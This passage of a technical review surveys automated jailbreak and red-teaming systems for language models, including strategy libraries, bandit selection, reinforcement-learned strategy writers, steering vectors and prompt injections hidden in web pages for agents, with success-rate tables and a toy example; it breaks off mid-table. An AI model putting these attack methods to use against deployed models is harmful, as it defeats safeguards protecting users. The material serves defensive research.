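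AutoRedTeamer also adds attacks from new research. It searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for jailbreak papers from the past year and rates their abstracts for novelty, difference from the attacks it already has, and reported success. From the highest-rated papers, a language model proposes either the published attack, if it needs only text access, or a new one that combines ideas from several papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code, and AutoRedTeamer tests the attack on part of HarmBench. If the attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the model revises it; otherwise, AutoRedTeamer adds it to the library.

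Zhou and colleagues report adding eight attacks this way, though their appendix describes 13. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only the human methods, 78% with only the added ones and 82% with both.

Memory made a much larger difference. The researchers tested three versions of the system against GPT-4o:

| How the system chose attacks | Attack success rate | Model calls per goal | Tokens per goal |
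|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 | 19,000 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 | 26,000 |
| At random | 12% | 20 | 23,000 |

Removing the memory lowered ASR by 26 points and raised the number of calls by half. If the test used the same 240 goals as the main experiment, the standard error of that difference is only about four points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with no record of past results, the language model's choices worked far better than those of the random version, so its own judgement matters too.

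This evidence is unusually clear because all three versions appear to have had the same attacks available, and only the way of choosing between them changed. Removing a library of written strategies, by contrast, deprives the attacker of both the ideas and the record of which ones worked.

In the same paper's comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more often than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o (76% against 69%), but less often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2% against 28%). Zhou and colleagues think Claude was robust to the simpler attacks that AutoDAN-Turbo uses. If so, a better search of AutoDAN-Turbo's library wouldn't have helped much, because no strategy in it was strong enough.

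### Evolving and grading strategies

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2025) changes its stored strategies as it uses them, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo keeps each strategy's definition as the summariser first wrote it. Genesis tests web agents, models that browse and act on websites, by hiding prompt injections in a page's code. For each task, it retrieves the ten strategies whose task descriptions are most similar to the current one. A language model then randomly alters those that scored below 5 out of 10 and combines the strengths of those that scored above 5.

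With GPT-4o running the agent, Genesis succeeded on 53.0% of tasks within ten attempts. Without the library and the module that writes it, success fell to 29.9%. Combining strong strategies contributed more than altering weak ones, since success fell to 41.3% without the combinations and to 49.0% without the alterations. With the newer GPT-5 running the agent, the full system succeeded on only 24.0% of tasks.

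In one Genesis experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the scores from the strategy library, which also removed the altering and combining of strategies, and the success rate fell to 35.1%. When they then stored the agent's full response with each strategy, still without scores, it recovered to 50.8%. The attacker could apparently learn almost as much from the agent's responses as from the scores and the steps that depended on them.

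ASTRA, presented in *An Automated Framework for Strategy Discovery, Retrieval, and Evolution* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2025), also learns from failure. It divides its strategies into three libraries by score. Attacks that score 10 go into the effective library with instructions for reuse, those that score above 5 go into the promising library with suggestions for improvement, and the rest go into the ineffective library with an explanation of what to avoid. AutoDAN-Turbo, by contrast, records only improvements, so it keeps no record of approaches that never work and may try them again on every new goal.

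Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed each library in turn and averaged the results over five target models, with up to ten attempts per goal.

| Libraries available | Attack success rate | Responses per success |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 71.9% | 2.9 |
| Without effective strategies | 58.6% | 3.6 |
| Without promising strategies | 65.3% | 3.3 |
| Without ineffective strategies | 65.4% | 3.1 |
| None | 48.5% | 3.9 |

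Past successes were the most useful, but the record of failures still added 6.5 points. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant of the five models, the three libraries together raised ASR from 17.5% to 36.0%.

### Searching by goal or by response

AutoRedTeamer, Genesis and ASTRA each lost between 23 and 26 points when their memory or library was removed. The target models, goals and judges differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the memory or library helped in all three. AutoRedTeamer and ASTRA search for similar requests and Genesis searches for similar tasks, so none of them searches by the target's response. The evidence that a library helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for AutoDAN-Turbo's way of searching one.

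In principle, searching by response has a clear advantage, because AutoDAN-Turbo can retrieve different strategies when it gets a different response, even if the library has not changed. A search by goal returns the same results on every attempt unless the library changes. ASTRA's library does change, because every attempt adds an entry under the current goal. But after three failures on a goal, those failures match it perfectly and can fill all three places that ASTRA reserves for ineffective strategies. The attacker then sees what it has just tried, but no failed strategies from other goals.

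This advantage may be small when the target model refuses outright. Refusals often use stock phrases and mention the topic of the request, so two similar refusals may just be about the same subject. Searching by response would then give much the same results as searching by goal. Searching by response should help most when the target model partly complies, because those responses give more information about what to try next. Running the same attacker and library with both kinds of search would test this directly.

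### When similar strategies crowd the library

A strategy library can fill up with near-copies. Suppose the summariser had also stored a booksellers' debate, a critics' debate and a panel discussion, all with similarities above 0.9 and gains of about 6. The four closest entries would all be debates, and the suspect-by-suspect strategy would never be ranked. If the debate failed and the chatbot gave a similar response, the next search would return the same four entries.

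AutoDAN-Turbo has little protection against this. The attacker's instructions contain the goal and the retrieved strategies, but not the attempts that have just failed. Failures don't lower a strategy's gain either, so one that once gained 6 still counts as effective after failing twenty times in a row. The attacker has to look for something new only when every retrieved strategy has a gain below 2. AutoRedTeamer avoids this problem because each failure lowers a strategy's running success rate. The bandit methods described in the next section also learn from repeated results.

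The summariser is supposed to prevent duplicate strategies, but it has to identify them from names and short definitions. In the paper's worked example, one search returned "Scenario-Based Role Play" and "Hypothetical Scenarios", whose definitions both involve placing the request in a hypothetical situation. The attacker used them together and got the lowest possible score. It succeeded on the next attempt, after the program instructed it to avoid both.

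It is hard to tell how common such overlaps are. The smaller attacker's library had 73 strategies, but it is unclear how many are distinct. People could usually tell them apart in the 20-case check, which suggests that most aren't exact duplicates. Liu and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.67 among ten attacks on the same goal. That figure doesn't show whether the strategies overlap, because Song and colleagues found about the same similarity between attacks that shared only a goal. In 2026, Jung and colleagues compared AutoDAN-Turbo with STAR-Teaming, which organises strategies and responses in a network.

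The AutoRedTeamer experiment shows that memory can help a lot despite these risks, at least when the library is small and records failures. Memory is clearly worth using for a team that wants as many successes as possible on a fixed list of goals. But the experiment measured only success and cost, not variety. AutoRedTeamer chose cheap, effective attacks more often as its memory filled, though Zhou and colleagues also saw it start using some methods it had neglected at first.

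They also tested each of the memory's best combinations on its own against Llama 3.1. One pairing of two human-written methods succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the full system, which chose from its whole library for every goal. The memory was valuable for finding that pairing, but afterwards an attacker could have matched the full system's success rate by using only that pairing.

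## Learning which strategy to try or invent next, 2025–2026

AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer look up what worked in a similar case. This helps only if a similar case exists, and AutoDAN-Turbo's library can keep returning a strategy that has stopped working. Several groups have since replaced the lookup with a model that learns from the verdict on each attack, either to choose the next strategy or to write a new one. A 2024 method that chooses strategies at random is the natural baseline.

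### Random combinations of real users' tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took its strategies, called tactics, from ordinary chatbot users. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities searched two public collections of conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful responses from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in every prompt and described any that weren't on the list. It found 105,438 tactics, which the researchers clustered by definition into 5,688 groups. Some tactics, such as hiding a harmful request in humour, had rarely appeared in earlier research.

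The program draws several tactics at random, and a language model uses them to rewrite a plain harmful request as an attack. Two classifiers discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful.

The researchers measured how often a method could find one, two, three, four and five different attacks on the same goal within 30 tries, and averaged the five rates. Two attacks counted as different if their similarity was below 0.75. A method that always finds one attack and never a second would score 20%. Against Vicuna, WildTeaming scored 88.1%, PAIR 59.5% and AutoDAN, an older method that evolves human-written templates, 19.4%. Their ordinary ASRs were much closer, with all three methods succeeding on between 89% and 95% of goals.

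Every attack in these tests dictated how the response should begin, because PAIR's instructions recommend doing so. The other tactics were drawn at random. When the researchers drew this one at random too, WildTeaming's score on a smaller set of goals fell from 86.8% to 80.5%.

The researchers also used WildTeaming to write training data. New WildTeaming attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data, compared with 71.0% without it. For jailbreaks written by people, the success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. The training data also had to include harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. A model trained only on harmful prompts refused 54% of these harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on the full dataset.

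Choosing attacks at random wastes most attempts on a resistant model. In a later test against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, only 876 of 10,000 random pairings of a request with a tactic worked. The test drew on 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, which make 672 million possible pairs, so 10,000 attempts covered almost none of them. Random choice also makes no use of earlier results, so it tries the kinds of pair that have always failed as often as the kinds that usually work.

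### A bandit that predicts which combination will work

Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One ran that later test in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). They kept WildTeaming's requests and tactics but replaced the random draw with a contextual bandit. Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler choosing among several machines also has to balance exploration and exploitation. A contextual bandit also receives a description of each option, so it can apply what it learns from one option to similar untried ones.

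Each trial has six steps:

1. The program draws 500 candidates at random, each pairing a request with a tactic.
2. An embedding model represents the request and the tactic, and the program compresses each embedding to ten numbers.
3. A small neural network takes these 20 numbers and predicts μ, the candidate's chance of success. The program also calculates σ², the uncertainty of the prediction.
4. The program draws a random score for each candidate from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and picks the candidate with the highest score.
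5. The attacker writes an attack from this pair, the target model responds, and the judge returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
6. The network adjusts its prediction toward the verdict, and the uncertainty falls for similar candidates.

This way of choosing is called Thompson sampling. A candidate can win because its predicted success is high or because its uncertainty is high enough to produce a lucky draw. The uncertainty is

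σ² = λ gᵀ U⁻¹ g

Here g lists how strongly each of the network's 2,201 weights affects the prediction for this candidate. U has one entry per weight, which starts at λ and grows by the square of the matching entry in g whenever the program chooses a candidate. λ controls how quickly the uncertainty falls.

A model with only two weights is small enough to update by hand. Suppose the request is always for the murderer's name in the book-club example, and two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each tactic. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so g is (x₁, x₂). Both weights start at 0.3, and λ is 1. The program happens to choose the diary, whose numbers are 1 and 0, and the judge returns 1. The prediction was 0.3, which is 0.7 too low, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the first weight rises by 0.35 to 0.65. The second weight doesn't change because the diary's second number is 0. The first entry of U rises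 from 1 to 2.

| Tactic | Description | μ before | μ after | σ² before | σ² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's diary | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Librarians' debate | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Suspect by suspect | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction for the librarians' debate nearly doubles, although the program has never tried it. In this way, a network can learn about hundreds of millions of pairs from 10,000 trials. This depends on embeddings that place similar tactics close together. When Zymet and colleagues used embeddings from a model not trained to do this, the bandit learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

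If the program tries the suspect-by-suspect tactic and it fails, the program lowers its prediction for that tactic to 0.15. It would still choose the tactic over the librarians' debate about 33% of the time. With λ at 0.01 instead of 1, that would fall to about 0.1%, so the program would rarely try the tactic again after a single failure.

### More successes from fewer topics

Zymet and colleagues ran random choice and two bandits for 10,000 trials against each of three open models. One bandit used λ = 1, and the other used λ = 0.1 for Mistral and λ = 0.01 for the Llama models. The table shows the number of successful attacks, followed by the number of different requests among them.

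| Target model | Random | Bandit, λ = 1 | Bandit, small λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 / 2,408 | 3,626 / 3,021 | 5,673 / 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 / 864 | 1,552 / 1,321 | 4,500 / 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 / 1,763 | 2,465 / 2,240 | 5,579 / 1,900 |

Against Llama 3, the small-λ bandit had about five times as many successes as random choice, but its successes covered only 22% more requests. The bandit with λ at 1 had about a third as many successes as the small-λ bandit but covered more requests. On all three models, it is the better choice for a developer who wants to know which topics a model handles badly, even though its ASR is much lower.

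The small-λ bandit's successful attacks also became more alike over time. On Mistral, their average similarity rose from 0.26 in the first 500 to 0.42 at the end, while the cautious bandit's stayed near 0.27. Neither bandit could raise its score by repeating a successful attack, because the program blocks each exact pair of request and tactic once it has succeeded, but it doesn't block the same request with another tactic. In the Llama 3 run, the small-λ bandit concentrated on medical and health requests.

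It narrowed less in its tactics, using 2,933 different ones in its successful attacks on Llama 3. However, many of WildTeaming's tactics closely resemble each other. When Zymet and colleagues clustered the cautious bandit's successful tactics, they found nine families, and fiction, role play and obfuscation accounted for 80%.

Using three tactics per attack instead of one helped restore variety. Against Llama 3.3, with the same λ of 0.01, successes fell by a third, but the number of different requests rose by 43%.

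A bandit trained on one model can also help attack another. After training on Mistral, the small-λ bandit succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 with no further learning, almost three times the rate for random choice. When trained on Llama 3 itself, it reached 45.0%.

On HarmBench, the bandit reached a 93.4% attack success rate against Llama 3, compared with a published 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Both methods had up to 150 tries per goal, and the bandit had first been trained on other requests for 10,000 trials. But that many tries would also help random choice, and Zymet and colleagues don't report random choice's success rate with 150 tries, so the HarmBench result gives little indication of how much the learned choice contributed.

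### Choosing among ten trained attackers

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler bandit to choose among attackers. The attackers are ten small add-ons to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one for each of Rainbow Teaming's attack styles. Their training reward depended on whether a safety classifier labelled the attack itself unsafe, so training needed no responses from a target model. The system learns from responses only at test time, when the bandit uses them to learn which style to choose.

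The researchers compared two rules. With ε-greedy, the program uses the style with the best record 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule instead gives each style the score

average success + √2 × √(ln t / n)

where t is the total number of tries so far and n is the number with that style. Suppose role play has succeeded in six of ten tries and slang in one of two. Role play scores 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, and slang scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08, so UCB tries slang next. The ε-greedy rule would nearly always use role play.

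Exploration reduces successes at first and increases them later. On GPT-4o, UCB succeeded on 29.8% of AdvBench goals with one try each, while Atoxia, a trained attacker that doesn't adapt to the model it is testing, succeeded on 48.2%. With ten tries, UCB reached 93.3% and Atoxia 82.4%. The judge was a list of refusal phrases, so all four figures are probably too high. With HarmBench's classifier as judge, UCB reached 65.5% in ten tries and 85.0% in twenty on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

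Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit's choices can also show where a model is weak, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo those choices varied widely with the selection rule. ε-greedy used uncommon dialects 71% of the time and historical scenarios 6%, while UCB used historical scenarios most, at 35%, and dialects only 10%. A style may therefore dominate partly because it happened to succeed early.

Using a bandit to choose styles helped most when the attackers were weak. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with one try per goal, the bandit raised the success rate of untrained attackers from 38.5% to 50.9%. It raised the rate of trained attackers only from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of three of the 104 test goals that could easily be chance. It also reduced the variety of the trained attackers' styles, with evenness falling from 0.98 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means equal use.

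Both bandits choose from a fixed list and cannot add strategies to it. The Capital One bandit can learn that an unusual pairing works, and its attacker may combine the two parts in a new way.

### Training a model to write strategies

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to invent attack strategies. One copy of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna writes a strategy, and a second copy uses it to rewrite specific harmful requests. Only the first copy is trained. It isn't given the requests, so it has to find strategies that work on many of them.

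The strategy writer is hard to train because a resistant model refuses nearly everything. If every attempt earns 0, a near miss gets the same reward as a hopeless idea. Auto-RT deals with this problem in two ways.

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, ICLR 2026) checks each attempt before scoring it, a step called dynamic strategy pruning. If the strategy is too similar to earlier ones, or the rewritten request no longer asks for the same thing, the attempt ends there with a penalty. If the attempt passes, its reward depends only on success, so extra novelty can't make up for a failed attack.

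Auto-RT also tests each attack on a copy of the target model that the researchers have weakened by fine-tuning it on harmful responses. The reward is 0 if the weakened copy gives a safe response, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful one, and 2 if both models do. Suppose the target responds harmfully to one attack in 1,000 and the weakened copy to one in 20. About ten attacks in a batch of 200 would then earn a reward, compared with about one in every five batches if Auto-RT tested only on the target. The strategy writer can learn from those ten and move toward attacks that also work on the target.

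Fine-tuning that weakens the copy too much damages it, and its responses no longer indicate what would nearly work on the original. The researchers make a series of copies with increasing amounts of harmful training and send the same attacks to all of them. Normally, an attack that works on one copy should also work on every weaker copy. The order breaks when a weaker copy refuses. Each copy's First Inverse Rate is the share of attacks for which the order first breaks at that copy. The researchers use the last copy before this rate rises sharply, and on six target models this choice produced the most successful attacks.

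### Attacking again after a defence

The January 2025 version of *Auto-RT* includes a useful test of how varied an attacker's strategies are. The researchers attacked a model, defended it against the strategies they had found, and attacked it again. An attacker with only one good strategy should do much worse in the second round. The table shows the results on Vicuna 7B, with the average similarity between strategies in the last column.

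| Method | First attack | After the defence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | 29.6% | 6.3% | 0.70 |
| Imitating successful strategies | 36.9% | 5.2% | 0.86 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Auto-RT | 56.4% | 46.8% | 0.57 |

Imitation came second in the first round and last in the second. A comparison with AutoDAN, averaged over 16 models, gave a similar result. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 55% to 18% after the defence, while Auto-RT's stayed at 38%, so a team that looked only at the first round would have chosen the attacker that was less effective in the second.

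Auto-RT's success rate against R2D2, a model specially trained to resist attacks, rose from 12% to 42% after the extra defence was added. The researchers see this as a sign of weakness in R2D2's original training, but the extra defence may also have disrupted that training.

On Vicuna 7B, adding only the weakened copy to ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 32.0% to 40.5% but made the strategies slightly more alike. Adding only the pruning raised the success rate to 36.5% and made the strategies more varied. Adding both raised it to 56.4%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

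The success rates are for each method's best 100 strategies, which the researchers chose by their results on the test goals themselves. This inflates every figure, and it favours Auto-RT in particular because its strategies varied more in quality. Auto-RT's advantage differed widely between models. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, its success rate was 48%, compared with 6% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but on the 9-billion-parameter version both methods reached 45%.

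Outsiders can't fine-tune most commercial models on harmful responses, so the Auto-RT researchers suggest weakening these models with harmful examples in the prompt. When they tried this on two open models of about 70 billion parameters, Auto-RT succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Recombining strategies inside a model

In *STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "strategy collapse" for attackers' tendency to settle on a few familiar patterns, such as role play or warnings about bad consequences. They attribute this to attackers exploiting whatever has already earned a high reward instead of exploring. To address it, their method, here called the steering-vector method, generates strategies separately from the attacks that use them. STAR is unrelated to STAR-Teaming, the network method described in the next section.

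A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list that researchers add to the activations to change what the model writes. They usually make one by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for its opposite, such as polite text from toxic text. But a strategy like role play has no clear opposite, so Liu and colleagues find its vector by trial and correction:

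1. A language model writes 100 strategies and rephrases each one 100 times.
2. For each strategy, the program starts with a random vector and adjusts it until a model told only to write a jailbreak strategy tends to produce that one. The model's own weights don't change.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the main directions in which the 100 vectors differ.
4. The program mixes these directions in random proportions to make a new vector.
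5. The model, with the new vector added to its activations, writes a new strategy in ordinary words.

The formula for a new vector is

v = m + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where m is the average of the 100 vectors, the cᵢ are the directions, and each wᵢ is a random number with mean 0. Its variance equals the variance of the original vectors along that direction, so the new vectors are spread out in much the same way as the old ones.

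All this happens inside the model that writes the strategies, so the method doesn't need access to the target model's activations. It uses the target's responses only to train a separate attacker, which learns by reinforcement learning to turn any given strategy into a working attack. Because the responses don't affect the strategies, no reward favours those that have already worked. This protects the strategies from collapse, but it also prevents the method from tailoring new ones to a particular model's weaknesses.

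### How varied the new strategies are

Liu and colleagues compared 500 strategies from their steering-vector method with 500 from AutoDAN-Turbo. The average distance between strategies was 0.51 for their method and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Clustering produced about 198 groups for their method and 84 for AutoDAN-Turbo, counting each outlier as its own group. The two methods were close on other measures. For example, the steering-vector strategies occupied 17.8% of the cells in a grid dividing the embedding space, and AutoDAN-Turbo's occupied 15.9%.

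Distances between strategies are more informative than distances between attacks, which mostly reflect the topic of the request. A strategy has no topic, so two distant strategies are more likely to be different approaches. Some strategies could also be far apart because they make no sense, but this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. With five randomly chosen strategies per goal, the method succeeded on 75% of goals against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 77% with its five best.

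The variety depends heavily on the starting strategies:

| Source of the strategies | Average distance | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors from 20 strategies | 0.18 | 76% |
| Steering vectors from 50 strategies | 0.37 | 79% |
| Steering vectors from 100 strategies | 0.50 | 77% |
| The 100 starting strategies themselves | 0.35 | not reported |
| Asking the model directly | 0.16 | not reported |

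With 20 starting strategies, the steering vectors gave hardly more variety than asking the model directly. This doesn't show up in the success rate, which depends mostly on the trained attacker. When GPT-4 Turbo supplied the strategies instead, the same attacker still succeeded on 76% of goals. With an untrained attacker, the success rate on Llama 2 fell from 77% to 30%.

The researchers also used their strategies as a starting point for GPTFuzzer, which keeps and rewrites whatever works. The combination succeeded more often than either method alone, but the strategies became less varied. Adding feedback from successes had brought back some of the narrowing, which supports their explanation of strategy collapse.

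### What each method can discover

| Method | What it chooses or writes | How the target model's responses guide it | Can it add a strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | Random sets of known tactics | They don't | No, only new combinations |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Pairs or larger sets of requests and tactics | Pass-or-fail verdicts | No, only new combinations |
| Red-Bandit | One of ten styles | Pass-or-fail verdicts | No |
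| Auto-RT | A written strategy | Verdicts on the target and its weakened copy | Yes |
| Steering-vector method | A written strategy | They train only the attacker | Yes |

A bandit is the better tool when some of the known strategies work and the problem is finding them in few attempts. It can't help if none of them work on the target model. Auto-RT and the steering-vector method might help in that case, although Auto-RT needs thousands of attempts and the steering-vector method needs a varied set of strategies to start from.

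Trying more strategies doesn't always make an attack more successful. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that span several messages, compared a method that works through a list of strategies with Crescendo, which uses one fixed strategy and varies the conversation at random. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, while the other method improved slowly as it moved down its list. One good strategy may therefore be enough to show that a model can be broken, but a defence against that strategy could stop all of Crescendo's conversations.

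In their work on prompt injection, He and colleagues try to reward new strategies directly. Their program breaks successful attacks into strategy components, stores these in a dictionary, and gives the attacker a higher reward for a strategy that the dictionary doesn't cover. It keeps updating the dictionary so that the attacker can't repeat one uncovered strategy indefinitely. It also learns from both recent and older successes, so the attacker can't return to a strategy once it has dropped out of the dictionary. Unlike the steering-vector method, this approach still uses the target model's verdicts while making repetition less rewarding.

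It is still unclear how many of the invented strategies are new to people. Liu and colleagues found some that were missing from their 100 starting strategies, including one that breaks up a request's grammar and one that poses a paradoxical choice. A harder test would compare the invented strategies with the 5,688 groups of tactics that WildTeaming collected from chatbot users.

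## A network linking strategies to responses, 2026

AutoDAN-Turbo uses the target model's response to search its strategy library, but the results can be filled with versions of one strategy, leaving out others. The bandit methods update after every verdict but don't use the response to select a strategy. *STAR-Teaming* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2026) groups both strategies and responses, and uses the links between the groups to select what to try next.

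Jung and colleagues call this structure a strategy-response multiplex network. A multiplex network has several layers, in this case one of strategies and one of responses. Each layer contains communities, groups of nodes more closely linked to each other than to the rest. Several language-model agents generate the attacks, and the method needs only the text of the target's responses. They say grouping keeps the search from repeating itself, since it can treat many similar strategies as one region. Grouping also makes the results easier to interpret, because a developer can see which kinds of strategy work on a model without reading hundreds of separate attacks.

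The book-club chatbot can show how such a network works. The example is heavily simplified and uses a standard method for each step, so its formulas may differ from STAR-Teaming's.

### Grouping the responses

Suppose the chatbot has given three refusals and three hints. A program embeds all six responses and links any two whose cosine similarity is above 0.3, using the similarity as the weight of the link. Any two refusals have a similarity of 0.8, as do any two hints. One apologetic refusal has a similarity of 0.4 to one hint. All other pairs fall below the cutoff.

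The program now needs a way to compare possible groupings. The usual measure is modularity, which Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes as the basis of one of the most sensitive methods for detecting communities. It compares the links inside each community with the links one would expect there by chance. For a network with weighted links, *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) gives the formula

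Q = (1/2W) Σ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ), summed over all pairs of nodes i and j

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of the links at node i, and W is the total weight in the network. The last factor is 1 if both nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2W is the weight the pair would have on average if the nodes were linked at random.

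The total weight in the example is 5.2. The links among the refusals add up to 2.4, or 46% of the total, while 25% would be expected if the links were random. The difference is 0.21, and the links among the hints add another 0.21.

| Grouping | Modularity |
|---|---|
| Refusals in one community, hints in the other | 0.42 |
| Apologetic refusal moved in with the hints | 0.12 |
| All six responses together | 0 |
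| Six communities of one | −0.17 |

A program can check every grouping of six responses, but six thousand responses have too many groupings to check. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so programs use approximate searches for large networks. The most popular one, the Louvain algorithm, moves nodes one at a time into the community where the move raises modularity most. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process.

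Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious flaw in the Louvain algorithm. It can move a node that holds a community together into another community, and the two halves left behind may stay in one community with no link between them. For example, if the librarians' debate is the only link between a group of fictional strategies and a group of strategies for requesting both sides of an argument, and the algorithm moves the debate to another community, the program may still treat the two groups as one kind of strategy. In the paper's tests, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected.

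Their alternative, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step between moving the nodes and merging them. It breaks each community into single nodes, then joins only well-connected parts within that community, so a community that should split can do so in the next round. Traag and colleagues prove that every community the algorithm produces is connected, but not that the grouping is the best possible. The algorithm also makes some choices at random, so two runs on the same log can produce different communities.

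### How finely to divide the strategies

The program groups strategies in the same way, by embedding their descriptions. The reader's diary, the librarians' debate and the sequel pitch might form one community, which could be called fiction. The crossword clue and quiz night might form a second, called puzzles, and asking about each suspect in turn might belong to a third, called elimination.

The number of communities depends partly on a setting called the resolution, which multiplies the chance term in the formula. Higher values produce more and smaller communities. In *Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model* (2022), which uses similar methods to study cultural history, one network split into eight communities at a resolution of 1 and five at 0.5. The researchers preferred the five because they were easier to interpret, and warned that the communities were tools for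 interpretation rather than a ground truth. The same caution applies to a count of a model's weaknesses, because a developer can reduce the number of weak spots on a chart by lowering the resolution, without fixing the model.

Modularity can also merge small communities as the network grows, even if they haven't changed. Two communities merge when the weight of the links between them, multiplied by 2W, exceeds the product of their total weights. The refusals and the hints each have a total weight of 5.2 (counting both ends of the links inside them), and the link between them has a weight of 0.4. They merge once W, the network's total weight, passes 33.8, about six and a half times its size in the example. After enough other responses have come in, the program would therefore no longer distinguish hints from refusals, the difference that searching by response was supposed to exploit. Raising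 the resolution prevents this merger. So does replacing modularity with a measure that compares the density of links with a fixed threshold, which Traag and colleagues also describe.

### From a log of attempts to link strengths

Grouping strategies and responses into communities makes the record of past attempts much easier to learn from. Suppose a log contains 10,000 attempts, with 100 strategies and 5,000 different responses. There are 500,000 possible pairs of a strategy and a response, so the log has little data on any one of them. With ten communities of strategies and eight of responses, there are only 80 pairs, with an average of 125 attempts each.

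The next step is to turn these attempts into link strengths. Take 200 attempts that followed a hint:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 60 | 40 |
| Other strategies | 20 | 80 |

The Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets, can describe a table like this. It treats a magnet as many small parts that each take one of two states, and predicts how often each pattern of states will occur from the strength of the links between the parts. The inverse Ising problem is to work backwards from observed patterns to the links. Here, let x be 1 if an attempt used fiction and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model is

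P(x, y) = exp(Jxy + ax + by) / Z

J is the link strength. The numbers a and b allow for how common fiction and success are overall, and Z makes the four probabilities add up to 1. (Physicists usually use the values −1 and 1 instead, which changes the scale of J.)

The program looks for the values that make the log most probable. In the table, 30% of attempts used fiction and succeeded. If there were no link, one would expect 20%, because half the attempts used fiction and 40% of all attempts succeeded. J therefore has to be positive, and the program raises it until the model also predicts 30%. With only two variables there is a shortcut:

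J = ln((60 × 80) / (40 × 20)) = ln 6 ≈ 1.8

If fiction then fails twenty more times after a hint, J falls to ln 4, or about 1.4. Those failures would not change AutoDAN-Turbo's record of the strategy's gain.

With many communities there is no such shortcut, but there is still only one best answer. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017), a review of the method, explains why. The slope of the log-likelihood in any direction is the difference between an average in the data and the same average under the model. As the program raises J, the model's average rises, so the slope falls. It falls at a rate equal to a variance, here that of xy, and a variance is never negative. The log-likelihood therefore has a single peak, and a program that always climbs will reach it from any starting point.

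However, the best-fitting link strength J can be infinite. If an unusual response has appeared three times and puzzles worked every time, increasing J always improves the fit. The usual remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large link strengths, so the program requires more evidence before it gives a pair a strong link.

The best answer is unique only if the communities also stay fixed. If a second run of the Leiden algorithm groups the sequel pitch with the puzzles, the program has to fit a different table, which has its own best answer.

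Fitting all the links together can also correct the common mistake of crediting one strategy with another's effect. Suppose the attacker adds flattery to 80 of the 100 fiction attempts and to 20 of the 100 others, and flattery has no effect. The success rate would still be 52% with flattery and 28% without it, only because most of the attempts with flattery also used fiction. A model that includes both strategies would set the link between flattery and success to zero, since fiction succeeds 60% of the time with or without flattery.

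Biologists use the same correction to work out which parts of a protein lie close together, by comparing versions of the protein from many species. *Inverse statistical problems* describes a case in which about half of the 20 most strongly correlated pairs were far apart. Using the fitted links instead led to considerably fewer errors.

### Choosing the next strategy

The program can now use the link strengths to choose. When a response arrives, it finds the response's community r and picks a strategy community s with probability

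P(s | r) = exp(βJᵣₛ) / Σ exp(βJᵣₜ), summed over all strategy communities t

This is the same exponential weighting that DeepMind's few-shot method used to pick examples. The constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the program favours the best link. With rounded link strengths of 2, 1 and 0 after a hint, the probabilities are:

| Strategy community | Link strength | β = 1 | β = 3 |
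|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 2 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
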